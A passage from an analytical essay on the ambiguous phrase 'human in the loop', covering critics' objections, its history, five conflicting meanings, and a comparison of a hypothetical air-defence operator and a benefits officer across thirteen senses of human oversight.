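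DiNapoli also thinks that focusing on the loop draws attention away from designers. In August 2017 the steering control of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* passed to another console by accident, and the crew became confused. The ship collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first report blamed the crew's mistakes and complacency, but safety investigators later found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made such mistakes more likely. The case is good evidence that an organisation can blame operators for a designer's faults, but weaker evidence against the phrase, because DiNapoli does not show that talk of loops influenced the Navy's report.

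He would replace "human in the loop" with "meaningful human control", which he generally defines as a person's ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes. Unlike most earlier definitions, his does not require the person to be able to intervene after launch. His definition supplies the minimum requirement he finds missing, but "shape" needs as much explanation as "in the loop" does. For example, a commander who restricts a munition to one valley has shaped the outcome, even if she cannot call the munition back.

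Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase to the "greenwashing" of polluting products. They use "humanwashing" for language that presents a system as favorably as possible by mentioning a human without disclosing what that person does. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues say this gave companies an incentive to claim a human in the loop without explaining further.

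Their most basic objection is that many of these systems have no return path, and therefore no loop. A program that helps decide on loans collects information from many sources and does not routinely send the decision back to them. This fairly describes a single decision, but is less true of an organisation over several years. Borrowers default or repay, refused applicants appeal, and the lender may use the results to retrain its program. But these results may never reach the clerk who approved the loans, so it is worth asking whether reviewers learn how their decisions turned out.

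Wilson and colleagues accept that a real loop exists when people's corrections train a model, but they point out that such loops are not designed to provide oversight. They also criticize attempts to reverse the phrase and put the computer "in the loop", as Natarajan and colleagues do with AI, because the reversed phrase still implies a loop and reduces the many ways people and machines work together to a position in it.

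Their history is less reliable. They suggest that a 1978 diagram by Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks "may be one of the earliest to exhibit a loop". It shows a machine whose sensors and actuators form a loop without a person, and a longer loop through a human who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. But engineers had analysed people in closed loops by the early 1950s, and Smith's 1967 volume describes a pilot who monitors or interrupts a system that is stable without him. The arrangement is therefore at least eleven years older than the diagram, though Smith's account does not settle who first drew it.

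### What the critics would keep

Most of the critics accept the phrase in some contexts. DiNapoli thinks it may be useful for isolated, clearly defined decision cycles. Anderson and Fort do not object to its practical use in fields such as robotics and machine learning, though they find that use often inconsistent. Wilson and colleagues accept it for robots that a person controls remotely. Providence complains mainly about people who do not say which loop they mean.

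One reply to critics of the phrase is that it works if the writer specifies the loop and the person's job in it. McRuer and Krendel could write "pilot-in-the-loop" without confusing anybody because their readers knew which error the pilot saw and what the stick did. Some military writers still find the idea useful for analysis. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), for example, describes how growing autonomy erodes the "decision loop" and proposes a model to make that erosion visible.

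A long technical standard can define "human on the loop" once and then use the term to avoid repetition. The term is unnecessary in a single sentence that already gives the full specification, such as a manual's statement that a gun will fire in eight seconds unless the operator presses a key. Problems arise when somebody copies the term into a press release without its definition. A different term would not prevent this, since "meaningful control" and "effective oversight" also need definitions.

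### Five conflicts

Many disagreements about humans in the loop come from five conflicts between its meanings.

1. **Component or authority.** Designers try to simplify a component's job, but somebody with authority may have the right to decide even if a machine would do it better.

2. **A stage before removal or a permanent safeguard.** Pedelty expected engineers to keep a person only until they could copy what she did, whereas many laws and weapons policies keep her so that the machine does not act alone.

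3. **Approving each act or being able to stop it.** The difference matters most when she does nothing.

4. **Training a model or judging its output.** A trainer cannot stop a bad decision, while a reviewer can stop it and leave the program just as likely to make the same mistake tomorrow.

5. **Accuracy or accountability.** A reviewer who makes decisions slightly less accurate may still be worth having if she answers for the result and has real influence over it.

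### Two people at work

In a hypothetical air-defence battery, the system detects an approaching object, classifies it as hostile and fires eight seconds later unless the operator presses a key to veto the shot. She has no other control over the system.

A benefits officer uses a different program, which recommends whether to grant or refuse each claim. No decision takes effect until she confirms it, and she may reverse any recommendation. She has 400 recommendations to review in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds for each without breaks, and nobody tells her about appeals.

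| Sense of "in the loop" | Air-defence operator | Benefits officer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept informed (everyday speech) | Yes | Yes |
| Part of a feedback loop (control engineering) | No, the machine aims and fires by itself | No, the results do not come back to her |
| Live participant in a simulation | No, the battery is real | No, the claims are real |
| Supervisor of an automated process | Yes | No, she handles every case |
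| Teacher of a learning program | No, unless developers train it on her vetoes | No, unless developers train it on her changes |
| Helper to a program that decides (Natarajan and colleagues) | Yes | No, she has the final say, so this is "AI in the loop" |
| Must approve each act (commonest policy use) | No, she is on the loop | Yes |
| Can intervene in every decision cycle (EU experts, 2019) | Yes | Yes |
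| Has meaningful involvement (data protection law) | Not applicable to the weapon | Doubtful at 72 seconds a file |
| Takes part in a particular decision, effectively or not (Crootof and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Affects the computation (Chiodo and colleagues) | Only trivially, since she can only stop it | Yes on paper, but only trivially if she copies the program |
| Can answer for the result (accountability) | Yes, though perhaps unfairly | Yes, though perhaps unfairly |
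| Understands what is happening (research on pilots and drivers) | Her job description cannot show this | Her job description cannot show this |

Both women clearly count in only four of the thirteen rows: being informed, being able to intervene, taking part in a decision and answering for it. None of the four requires them to catch a mistake.

In the most common policy usage, the officer is "in the loop" and the operator is only "on the loop". The officer also has nine times as long for each decision. But if it takes six minutes to read a claim properly, she could read only 80 a day and would have to confirm the other 320 unread. If she divided her time equally among all 400, she would read none of them properly.

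The operator has a narrower question to answer. If her screen shows the object's height, speed and identification signal separately from the program's classification, she may notice within eight seconds that the "missile" is a climbing airliner. She can't check the classification if the screen shows only a symbol for a hostile target. Depending on the screen, she could stop a larger share of her system's errors than the officer does. Planting errors would be one way to test this.

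If the designers change the system so that it fires only after the operator presses a key, the most common policy usage would describe her as "in the loop" rather than "on the loop", though she still has the same screen and the same eight seconds. If she looks away at the wrong moment, the battery will no longer shoot down an airliner, but it will let a missile through.
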